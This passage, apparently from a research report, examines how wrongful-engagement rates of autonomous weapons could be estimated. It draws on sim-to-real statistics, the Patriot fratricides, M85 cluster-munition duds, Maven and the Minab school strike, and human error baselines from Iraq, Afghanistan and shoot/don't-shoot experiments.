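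### Using simulation to save live trials

An imperfect simulator can still reduce the number of live trials if testers correct its results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair some simulated trials with real ones and use this estimate:

rate in all simulated trials + average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs

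For example, a weapon might make errors in 2% of 10,000 simulated missions. In 200 missions run both in simulation and with the real weapon, the real weapon makes five errors and the simulated one makes three, a difference of one percentage point. Adding that difference to the simulated rate gives a corrected estimate of 3%. In tests with robots that handle objects, this method required 20 to 25% fewer real trials, but it gave no reduction when the gap between simulation and reality was too large.

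Simulation can reduce the number of real tests needed much more for measurements that vary smoothly. In *Sim2Val* (2025), 138 real driving episodes at intersections, each paired with a simulated one, gave as precise an estimate of the car's closest distance to another vehicle as 807 unpaired episodes would have. The simulator predicted this distance very well. Weapon testers could use the same approach to measure how far away a drone recognises civilians. They would learn less about wrongful attacks, which may not happen at all in 138 trials.

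*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) concludes that its safety test for robots trained in simulation may need more real data as the gap between simulator and reality widens.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe a different method, in which a poor simulator can increase the number of real trials needed but can't make the result invalid. Before each real trial, a program places an imaginary bet against every possible error rate. It uses a collection of simulators to decide how much to bet, giving more influence to those that have predicted well, but only real trials determine the winnings. If the winnings from betting against a rate reach 20 times the original stake, testers can reject that rate at 95% confidence. The rates they can't reject form a confidence range. In their experiments, these ranges were about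 half as wide as those from existing methods, and about a third narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

For a weapon that never fails in testing, this method can't beat the ordinary zero-failure test. When the program bets against an error rate *p*, the most it can do after a clean trial is multiply its winnings by 1/(1 − *p*). To reject the rate after *n* clean trials, it therefore needs:

1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 20

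This is the same condition as (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Even with a perfect simulator, testers using this method would need 2,995 live trials without an error to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000.

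## The record of weapons already in use

The record of weapons in service should be the best evidence of how often they attack the wrong people, because no test range or simulator can fully reproduce real civilians, friendly forces and enemies. But militaries usually know about some of a weapon's errors without knowing how many chances it had to make them. The American Patriot air-defence system is a rare case in which outsiders can estimate both, because advisers to the Pentagon published figures on its use in Iraq in 2003.

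### Patriot in Iraq

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the batteries had to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles and protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. They were not assigned to engage aircraft, but they shot down an American F/A-18 and a British Tornado in separate incidents, killing three crew members.

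The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. According to Fox News, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

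The Patriot batteries followed a largely automatic protocol, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. This would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew has little time to consider each target. But in Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had faded, so they were less able to catch the software's mistakes.

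A second safeguard failed. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal to identify them as friendly, and a correct answer should stop a battery from firing even if its software has misclassified the aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that this equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Those exercises had revealed the weakness before the war, but nobody had fixed it. The batteries also had poor links to other radars that could have corrected their errors.

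Patriot succeeded in at least eight of its nine engagements against missiles, and probably in the ninth. A test that measured only whether it intercepted missiles would have given it an almost perfect score.

### The error rate behind two losses

The Defense Science Board noted that the number of possible encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft was "in the millions", so even very unlikely failures could lead to losses. By the Board's figures, if each of the 41,000 flights came within view of all 60 or so batteries, there were 2.46 million encounters. The loss of two aircraft would then mean one error per 1.23 million encounters, with an upper confidence bound on the error rate of about one in 390,000.

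The same two losses give very different rates for other units of exposure:

| Exposure | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Possible encounters | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Days in the field, added up over all batteries | 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated the rate per engagement and called the result, 18%, unacceptable. With only 11 engagements, the true rate could have been as high as 47%. The rate per encounter looks excellent and the rate per engagement looks terrible because of the base rate problem, as there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

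Ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed an error this rare. A weapon that makes one error in 1.23 million encounters has a 99.8% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without an error. For a 95% chance of no losses during the whole invasion, the error rate could have been no higher than about one in 48 million, and testers would have needed about 144 million error-free encounters to demonstrate that rate.

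Reducing the number of encounters is easier. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, repairs to the identification equipment, and more control for operators. If corridors removed 90% of the dangerous encounters and the error rate stayed the same, the expected losses would fall from two aircraft to 0.2, and the chance of losing none would rise from about 14% to 82%.

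The figure of 2.46 million encounters is a rough guess, since many flights can't have passed near every battery. If the average flight came within view of three batteries, there were 123,000 encounters and the error rate was one in 61,500, which is 20 times as high. The calculation also treats encounters as independent, although the batteries shared software and training.

### Cluster munitions on the range and in Lebanon

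The published Patriot figures don't include an error rate from testing to compare with the one in Iraq. Cluster munitions allow that comparison. They are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter small explosives called submunitions. Submunitions that fail to explode, known as duds, can kill civilians years later.

In 2001 the Pentagon set a goal that no more than 1% of future American submunitions should fail. A 2008 policy would have banned the use after 2018 of any type that left more than 1% unexploded across the range of conditions it was meant for. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped that deadline and let commanders keep using older types until replacements arrived.

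The basic way to check such a limit is to fire the weapons onto a range and count the duds. Ten duds among 1,000 submunitions would be a rate of 1%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would be about 1.7%. To show with the same confidence that the true rate was below 1%, testers could accept no more than four duds among the 1,000.

Even that is too generous if the submunitions from one shell tend to fail together because they are the same age and land on the same ground. Suppose each shell holds 49 submunitions and the correlation between failures within a shell is 0.05. Twenty shells would then contain 980 submunitions but provide about as much information as 288 independent ones, so a test with no duds would give an upper bound on the dud rate of just over 1%.

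Official tests of the same submunition have produced very different failure rates. For the American M77, Human Rights Watch (2006) cites 5% from one Pentagon report, 16% from an earlier one and up to 23% from Congress's auditors. British tests found rates between 5% and 10%, depending mainly on the ground and the range.

The Israeli M85 seemed much better. Some versions have a device meant to destroy the submunition if its main fuze fails. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, the producers presented test results with failure rates as low as 1% that persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy it. In 2006 Norwegian testers found a failure rate slightly above 1%.

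Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon that year. Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007), a study carried out with Norway's defence research establishment and a bomb-disposal consultancy, put the failure rate in combat at around 10%, about ten times the rate in the Norwegian test.

Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. If the true failure rate were 10%, a test of 1,000 submunitions should produce about 100 duds and would be very unlikely to produce only ten. A better explanation is that the conditions differed. According to Human Rights Watch, a submunition's reliability depends on how it is delivered, its age, the air temperature and the ground it lands on. The M85s in the Norwegian test were eight or nine years old, while the Israeli stock was six or seven years older. Soft ground can also cushion the impact that should set off the fuze.

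The counting methods differed too. Testers know how many submunitions they fired, but a clearance team that found ten duds in a field in Lebanon had to estimate how many had landed there. If two shells carrying 49 submunitions each had hit the field, the failure rate was about 10%; if four had, it was about 5%. The investigators also had to distinguish M85s with the self-destruct device from the older version without it, since Israel has made both.

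The 10% figure is therefore an estimate, and it comes partly from an organisation that campaigns against cluster munitions. The Norwegian defence researchers accepted that the true rate could be higher or lower. But according to a presentation from Norwegian People's Aid, they found it very difficult to support a figure as low as 1%. Norway had bought the weapon, so its researchers were less likely to be looking for reasons to condemn it.

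The tenfold gap can't be used to estimate how much worse an autonomous weapon would select targets in combat, because a dud is a mechanical failure. A submunition doesn't classify anything, and no enemy tries to mislead its fuze. An autonomous weapon might do better than the comparison suggests, because it can hold its fire when a classification is uncertain. It might also do much worse, because streets and people vary in more ways than soil and temperature do.

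The comparison shows that a carefully measured rate can be wrong by a factor of ten when the weapon is older or the ground is softer than in the test. Firing another 10,000 new submunitions onto the same hard range would have made the test result more precise, but no closer to the rate in use. If this happens with a fuze, which relies on physics that engineers understand, officials have little reason to assume that a classifier will have the same error rate in the field as on the range.

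The number of weapons used also matters, not just the failure rate. Norwegian People's Aid calculates that if only 1% of the submunitions used in southern Lebanon in 2006 had failed, about 40,000 duds would still have remained.

### Drones in Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine are semi-autonomous. Like early versions of the Switchblade 600, they have automatic terminal guidance, which follows a target the operator has picked. The software could still cause a wrongful engagement, for instance by losing an army truck behind trees and locking onto a civilian car instead.

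No army or manufacturer appears to have published a rate for how often automatic targeting software fixes on the wrong object. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. That is a miss rate of more than 50%, from one manufacturer's experience, and it does not measure how often the software makes the first kind of error.

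Matviyuk also said that an operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians, and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Livingstone said the same. The drones' combat record is therefore a poor guide to what the software would do without an operator. It is an even poorer guide to what the software would do in a city, because many civilians have left the areas near the front.

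Complete results would also be hard to collect. The guidance matters most when jamming has cut the radio link, but the operator may lose the video at the same time. The explosion destroys the drone's camera and any onboard recording. Unless another drone films the impact, evidence is missing for the seconds when the software was in control.

Published figures for American targeting software also measure how well it recognizes objects, not wrongful attacks. The main system, Maven, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

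An experimental US Air Force program did worse in 2021. About 25% of its identifications were correct in real conditions, although it rated its confidence at 90%. Both systems have probably changed a great deal since, so these figures are better evidence that a system's confidence ratings should be checked in the field than of how today's software performs.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. There is no final figure, and other counts are higher, including reports of at least 175 dead cited in a letter from the U.S. Senate (2026).

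The UN mission concluded that the United States had carried out the strike and that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That finding would rule out a missile that missed the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The State Department rejected the findings, and the administration had not directly accepted responsibility by September. But officials briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry also said American forces had hit the school.

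Satellite images show that the building once stood inside the Revolutionary Guard compound, but that a wall separated it between 2013 and 2016. Public entrances and a painted sports field appeared later. The school also had a website that anyone could have found by searching.

How the building stayed on a target list is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from people who spoke anonymously about an unpublished investigation. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by Oman Observer, says that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation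 cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Commanders may also have had a later chance to catch the mistake. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence because they were in a hurry to supply targets. These accounts come from different news organisations and are consistent with each other, but nobody outside the government can check them against the investigation.

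Accounts differ more on the part AI played. Albergotti (2026) reported in March, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed human analysts. Central Command had compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, and the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can compare old and new satellite images and search public records.

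In September, Bloomberg reported that AI had played a larger role in the Minab strike than previously reported, citing people involved in the Pentagon's review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. Military records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended striking on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

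Both accounts trace the mistake to an outdated record that people had failed to correct, but they disagree about whether Maven made the error harder to notice. Albergotti may be right that a well-designed AI check would have found the school, and Bloomberg's sources may also be right that the system in use passed the old record along and made it look more reliable. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so the question is still open. The retired general David Petraeus said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision.

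Nothing in these accounts suggests that an autonomous weapon selected the school, so the strike doesn't measure such a weapon's error rate. If commanders believed the building was military, the strike would still count as a wrongful engagement, and the missiles' test record would have given no warning of it. If the UN mission is right about the point of impact, the missiles worked as designed.

An autonomous weapon that relies on a stored list of targets could fail in the same way. Testers could test for this by planting outdated records in a copy of the target database and counting how many pass every check. If they planted 299 and the staff and software caught them all, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such records would slip through. The planted records would have to be as hard to spot as real outdated ones, and the staff would have to work at wartime speed.

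American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One wrongly chosen target in 1,000 would be an error rate of 0.1%, but that figure includes only an error that became widely known. The UN mission alleges that a second American strike that day killed 22 civilians in the city of Lamerd. Central Command denies the allegation. Nobody has published a check of the other targets.

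### Why field records seldom give a rate

Armies rarely count a weapon's opportunities for error. Strike records list attacks, and the repository proposed in the Senate would list failures and near misses. Such records usually leave out the people a weapon observed but did not attack, who account for most of those opportunities.

Errors are also easy to miss. A soldier killed while trying to surrender may afterwards look like any other dead soldier. After a strike in enemy territory, the attackers may be unable to interview anyone. Militaries undercount civilian deaths even when people direct the strikes. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian harm and reduced its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff look for such deaths, from 40 people to nine during 2025.

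Missed errors weaken a clean record in a way that testers can calculate. Let *n* be the number of attacks and *d* the chance that investigators would recognise and record a wrongful engagement if one occurred. If they record none, the upper confidence bound on the true rate is about:

3 / (*dn*)

For 3,000 attacks with no recorded error, the results are:

| Share of wrongful engagements that investigators would record | Upper confidence bound |
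|---|---|
| All | 0.1% |
| Half | 0.2% |
| One in 10 | 1% |
| One in 100 | 10% |

A military that stopped looking for errors would end up with a perfect record and no useful bound at all.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking even the records that exist. The full Patriot report is classified. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is also secret, including its only recommendation, according to its public listing. After Minab, sources told Cohen that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with those involved, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The need to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy is a good reason for secrecy, but it is a weaker justification for withholding them from other American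 officers.

Without these records, researchers have to compare the harm before and after a military adopts a system. Shabibi (2026) did this for American strikes in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*. Civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI targeting has already made strikes safer, but it can't show that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes, their targets and the rules for approving them may also have changed.

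Far better data exist on driverless cars. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the American company Waymo had analysed more than 270 million miles driven without a human at the wheel and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo can calculate this because it knows how far every car has driven, injury crashes are hard to hide on a public street, and public records include a crash rate for human drivers.

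Waymo's 270 million miles are enough to measure common harms well. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 208 reported injuries over that distance but only about three deaths, so even Waymo has much less evidence about fatal crashes.

Albergotti compares the debate over military AI to the one over driverless cars, and suggests that autonomous weapons might be safer overall but still cause more outrage when they fail. That may be true, but no army has published a record that would show it. Albergotti also notes that automation allows more strikes, which a comparison of error rates can hide. If people choose the wrong target in one strike in 500 and carry out 300 strikes a day, they will make about six such errors in ten days. A system with half that error rate and 1,000 strikes a day would make about ten over the same period.

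An army that doesn't log everything could still get a useful error rate by choosing past attacks at random and investigating each one thoroughly. If 299 investigations found no wrongful engagement, and the investigators could be relied on to recognise one, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1%. If only one error in ten came to light, it would take about 3,000 attacks with no known errors to reach the same bound. The investigators would need the weapon's recordings and, where possible, access to the site and to witnesses. They would also have to include attacks that nobody has complained about, because some of those could contain unnoticed errors.

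## How often people make the same errors

Soldiers and pilots also attack the wrong people, so many proposals would accept an autonomous weapon that makes this mistake no more often than they do. CNA (2018), an American non-profit that analyses military operations, recommends that governments compare the rates of inadvertent attacks by autonomous and other weapons. CNA suggests that if the rate is lower for autonomous weapons, the legal duty to take feasible precautions might even oblige an army to use them. The Senate bill's exemption for unsupervised weapons calls for a similar comparison. Nobody can hold a weapon to a human standard without knowing how often people make such errors, but for one air war, estimates of how often a strike killed civilians range from one in 157 to one in five.

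### A ground survey of air strikes in Iraq

The estimate of one in five comes from *The Uncounted* (2017), Khan and Gopal's investigation for The New York Times Magazine. They chose three areas of northern Iraq that the Islamic State group (ISIS) had held: the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of Mosul. They visited the sites of all 103 air strikes they identified there from the period of ISIS rule. They interviewed witnesses, compared satellite images, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of fighters, and checked each reported death with local officials.

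By the American-led coalition's own count, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. The rate on the ground was 31 times as high. The Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, so coalition analysts compared the 103 sites with their own strike log:

| Sites included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All | 103 | about one in five |
| Within 600 metres of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 (23%) |
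| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) |

Six of the 30 strikes were deadly, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of deadly strikes is about 8% to 39%. Even 8% is 12 times the coalition's figure. The log was also incomplete. The coalition had published a video of a direct hit on Qaiyara's water plant, but analysts thought it was unlikely to have hit the plant because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away.

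Part of the 31-fold gap probably comes from location. Khan and Gopal surveyed built-up areas, while the coalition's total covers the whole country and includes artillery attacks. The rate varied even within the survey. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, which leaves about eight of the 63 strikes in the other two areas. In one of those, Shura, most civilians had left before most of the bombing.

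But there is direct evidence that the coalition undercounted deaths. In *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, Khan said the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths in the sample. Those included 21 from the strikes that hit within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's log.

Other gaps in the survey probably make its estimate too low. It left out western Mosul, where civilian deaths may have been highest, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the authority to call them in. Families of ISIS members had fled or were in camps, so the survey missed any children they had lost.

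The survey's figure of one in five includes civilians killed near a genuine target, so it is not a rate of wrongful engagements. Khan and Gopal found that this apparently happened in about a third of the deadly strikes. In about half, they found no discernible ISIS target nearby, which suggests a wrongful engagement in roughly one strike in ten. This figure is uncertain because some targets may have moved before the attack. In one case, an informant reported a mortar near a rail yard. Someone had moved it before the coalition's strike, which killed five members of a family.

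Having more time did not always prevent mistakes. A coalition drone filmed the home of Basim Razzo in Mosul for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed men opening a gate but no women or children, and the coalition decided this fitted an ISIS headquarters. But women in the city rarely went outside, to avoid the religious police. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the house and the one next door, killing Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew.

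### Deaths missing from official counts

The coalition judged the report of the Razzo deaths credible within six weeks, but left them out of its public total for more than a year. A spokesman blamed "an administrative oversight".

Sometimes a military records a mistake as a success. The Press Democrat's *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a 2016 attack on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. American special forces reported killing 85 fighters, but the bombs had killed more than 120 villagers. Reporters for the investigation analysed the military's casualty assessments and visited more than 100 sites (Khan, 2021, *The Civilian Casualty Files*). Such assessments can show why mistakes happen, but they cover only suspected cases of civilian harm, so they don't give an error rate for all strikes.

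The coalition has acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians over the whole war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300 deaths. Airwars draws on news reports, social media and accounts from other organisations. A former coalition commander argued that the coalition's critics often rely on questionable sources. Airwars' director said in 2017 that the group might be missing many deaths in Iraq, where local reporting was weak.

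In the newest official figure, the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting anyone killed in its strikes on boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Zahn objects that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims (*2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, 2026). Two attacks in Yemen caused more than 140 of the acknowledged deaths (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Those attacks account for over 90% of the acknowledged deaths but would add only two to a count of harmful strikes.

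Another recent estimate covers American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's target-recognition software in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives these figures from Shabibi's investigation:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
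| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled largely because the number of strikes more than doubled. The share of harmful strikes rose from roughly nine of 64 to 31 of 153, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before the software arrived, which changed the rules for strikes there.

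The Somali rate also depends on how much evidence is needed to count an incident. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared American actions since 2007 and 99 alleged incidents of civilian harm. Its estimate of civilian deaths uses only the 37 incidents with fair reporting or confirmation by American forces. The rate per declared action is 33% if all the allegations count and 12% if only those 37 do, though some incidents may have come from undeclared strikes.

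The Somali strikes from before December 2017 are more useful as a human baseline than later ones, because Maven may have helped find the later targets. The number of strikes it aided in Iraq and Syria is secret. Shabibi reports that during a 2019 raid in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the attack that followed killed two farm labourers. The military rejected a survivor's claim of harm. Although a human commander called in that attack, its outcome is a poor measure of what people would have done without the software.

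### Misidentification in Afghanistan and Iraq

Larry Lewis and his colleagues at CNA, who had access to military records, have analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from several wars. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that in about half of the incidents in Afghanistan, troops had mistaken civilians for the target. Commanders there had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target.

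Some of these mistakes came from how a person looked or behaved. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw people digging on a nearby ridge, and one seemed to have a weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers' attack killed one and wounded four. In other cases, surveillance crews correctly identified a fighter's vehicle but later confused it with a civilian one.

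The "about half" figure is a share of harmful incidents, so it doesn't measure how often troops misidentify civilians. It could be the same whether they did so in one operation in 100 or one in 10,000. CNA's 2018 report applies the figure to casualties instead, and the two shares could differ because some attacks harm far more people than others.

CNA also calculated how often strikes in Afghanistan harmed civilians, dividing the number that did by the total number of strikes, and gave the results to commanders. In January 2011, its analysts noticed that the rates were rising for several types of operation. Commanders changed their methods and the rates fell again. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean poorer performance, because it also depends on the surroundings, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation.

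Drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames the way the drones' users shared information and made decisions. In Uruzgan province in 2010, image analysts told a drone crew that there were children in a convoy, but the ground troops responsible for the decision never learned of it. The helicopter attack that followed caused 23 civilian casualties.

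The best-known figure for friendly fire has the same limitation as the figure for misidentification. American forces caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, or 17%. If other causes had produced twice as many casualties, the share would have fallen to about 10%, even though the troops had made just as many mistakes.

### Shoot/don't-shoot experiments

In an experiment, researchers know how many chances each participant had to make a mistake and which targets were armed. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review, covers 15 studies, nine of which asked participants to decide whether to shoot. The two errors in those studies, shooting an unarmed person and failing to shoot an armed one, correspond to a classifier's false positives and misses.

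*Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (2021) reports an experiment in which 24 participants with training ammunition each faced an armed attacker, an aggressive unarmed person and a passive unarmed person. The unarmed actors had instructions to obey every command. All 24 participants shot the attacker, six shot the aggressive unarmed person and two shot the passive one. The false positive rate was therefore 17% across the 48 encounters with unarmed people. The passive actor is the closest of the three to a surrendering soldier. The error rate for that actor was about 8%, but the confidence interval runs from 1% to 27%.

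*A Reasonable Officer* (2022) tested 122 police participants in one realistic scenario. Twenty-five of them shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone, and 14 shot a person with a knife who was threatening only self-harm. Each extra year of police service raised the odds of shooting the person with the knife by 12%.

The error rate also varies with the scenario. In *Heart rate of fire* (2024), participants wrongly fired in 26 of 125 "don't-shoot" scenarios (21%) but in 4 of 68 "fluid hostility" scenarios (6%).

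These rates are much higher than an army should expect per encounter on patrol, because researchers design scenes to provoke mistakes. In one, a bystander pulls out a phone and points it just after a shooting, which few real bystanders do. On the other hand, participants know that nobody will shoot them, so they may be calmer than soldiers in combat.

The design of a test can encourage people to shoot. In *Examining cognition in action* (2025), participants saw 25 pictures of armed people and five of unarmed people, each for one second, so a single mistake on the unarmed pictures meant a 20% error rate for those pictures. In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (2017), participants shot unarmed people more often than they failed to shoot armed ones, which was consistent with the task's scoring. A person's readiness to shoot depends on the consequences of each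 type of error, as a classifier's threshold does.

### Why these figures are not a false positive rate

Most of the field figures are shares of strikes or casualties, not of civilians observed, so they can't be compared directly with a classifier's false positive rate. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong people in 10% of strikes, a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and each side observes 1,000 civilians for every strike. The soldiers make one error per 10,000 civilians observed, and the classifier makes ten. Unless something else stops its false flags from leading to attacks, the classifier is ten times worse, even though 0.1% is 100 times lower than 10%.

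People also choose when to hold fire. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people apparently planting a bomb in a road. The crew had time to look from another angle, saw that the two were children, and did not fire. A count of strikes would not include that good decision.

Suppose soldiers face 100 possible targets, attack the 50 clearest and make one mistake, an error rate of 2% per attack. A machine attacks all 100 of the same targets and makes one mistake among the clear cases and four among the others, an error rate of 5%. The machine did as well as the soldiers on the clear cases, but it also attacked in the unclear cases, where the soldiers waited. With a suitable threshold for attacking, it could wait too, and an uncrewed weapon can often wait at less risk to its own side than soldiers can.

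Armies may also send machines on easier missions. CNA recommends trying autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water. This is sensible, but it could make a machine look safer than people even if it is worse in every setting:

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in open country | 1% | 2% |
| Error rate in towns | 10% | 15% |
| Share of attacks in towns | 80% | 10% |
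| Overall error rate | 8.2% | 3.3% |

### A fair comparison

To compare people and machines fairly, testers should give both the same scenes, in random order, and know the correct decision for every person in them. Both should be free to hold fire, and testers should report misses as well as wrongful engagements. The human crews should have the same training and workload as the crews who would otherwise do the job.

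A test of recognition should give soldiers and the machine the same sensor images, intelligence and time. But a soldier on the ground can also shout a warning or ask a local policeman, so a test that allows only a video feed would make soldiers look worse than they are. Before replacing soldiers with a machine, an army should also compare complete missions in which each uses its normal equipment and methods.

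Testers should score outcomes, regardless of who was to blame. CNA cites a 2015 study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault.

Before the test, officials also need to set a margin, the amount by which the machine's error rate may exceed the human rate. A margin of zero means that the machine must have a lower error rate than people.

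Let *p*₁ be the human error rate, *p*₂ the machine's and *D* the margin. The number of independent trials needed for each side is approximately:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂ + *D*)²

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly passing a machine whose error rate is exactly at the margin. The test is one-sided, meaning it looks for a difference in only one direction. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of passing a machine whose true error rate is *p*₂.

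If people err in 1% of trials and the machine in 0.5%, the formula gives about 3,700 trials for each. Testers would expect about 37 human errors and 18 machine errors. At 20 trials a day, the 7,400 trials would take just over a year.

| Human error rate | Machine error rate | Margin | Trials for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 | about 340 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0 | about 3,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0 | about 27,600 |
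| 1% | 1% | 0.5 percentage points | about 4,900 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1 percentage points | about 122,000 |

If people attack the wrong target as often as the Iraq survey suggests, a few hundred trials could be enough to show that a machine halves their error rate. A looser margin also shortens the test, but with a margin of 0.5 points in the fourth row, a machine that makes nearly 50% more errors than people could pass.

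Testers can save effort by giving people and the machine the same scenes and counting those where only one of them is wrong. If half of the machine's errors are on scenes that people also get wrong, about 2,500 shared scenes are enough in the 3,700-trial example.

The human trials must also include enough different crews. If 37 crews complete 100 trials each, and the correlation between results within a crew is only 0.02, the 3,700 trials provide about as much information as 1,240 independent ones. Adding crews helps because different people have different weaknesses, but adding drones that run the same software helps much less because they share the same faults.

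### One fault in every copy

One objection to the human benchmark is that machines can match people's average error rate and still be more dangerous, because they share faults. If 1,000 human crews each make one attack a day, with an independent 1% chance of error, they will make about ten wrongful attacks a day, and usually between four and 17. Now suppose 1,000 drones also make one attack a day each, but share a fault that makes them all attack the wrong target in a kind of weather that occurs one day in 100. Their average error rate is also 1%, but they make 1,000 wrongful attacks on that day and none on the other 99.

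A test might miss the fault. If testers spread 3,700 drone trials over 185 days, there is about a 16% chance that none of those days will have the dangerous weather. Officials therefore need limits on both the average rate of wrongful attacks and the number the whole force could make in a day.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that once developers find a fault, they can correct it in every copy. Armies often find it harder to pass on lessons. American forces in Iraq changed their checkpoint methods in 2005 and harmed fewer civilians, but CNA found that they did not carry the changes over to Afghanistan. According to Lewis's account in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, the military in Afghanistan investigated incidents between 2006 and 2009, changed its guidance and promised to prevent a repeat, but similar incidents kept happening.

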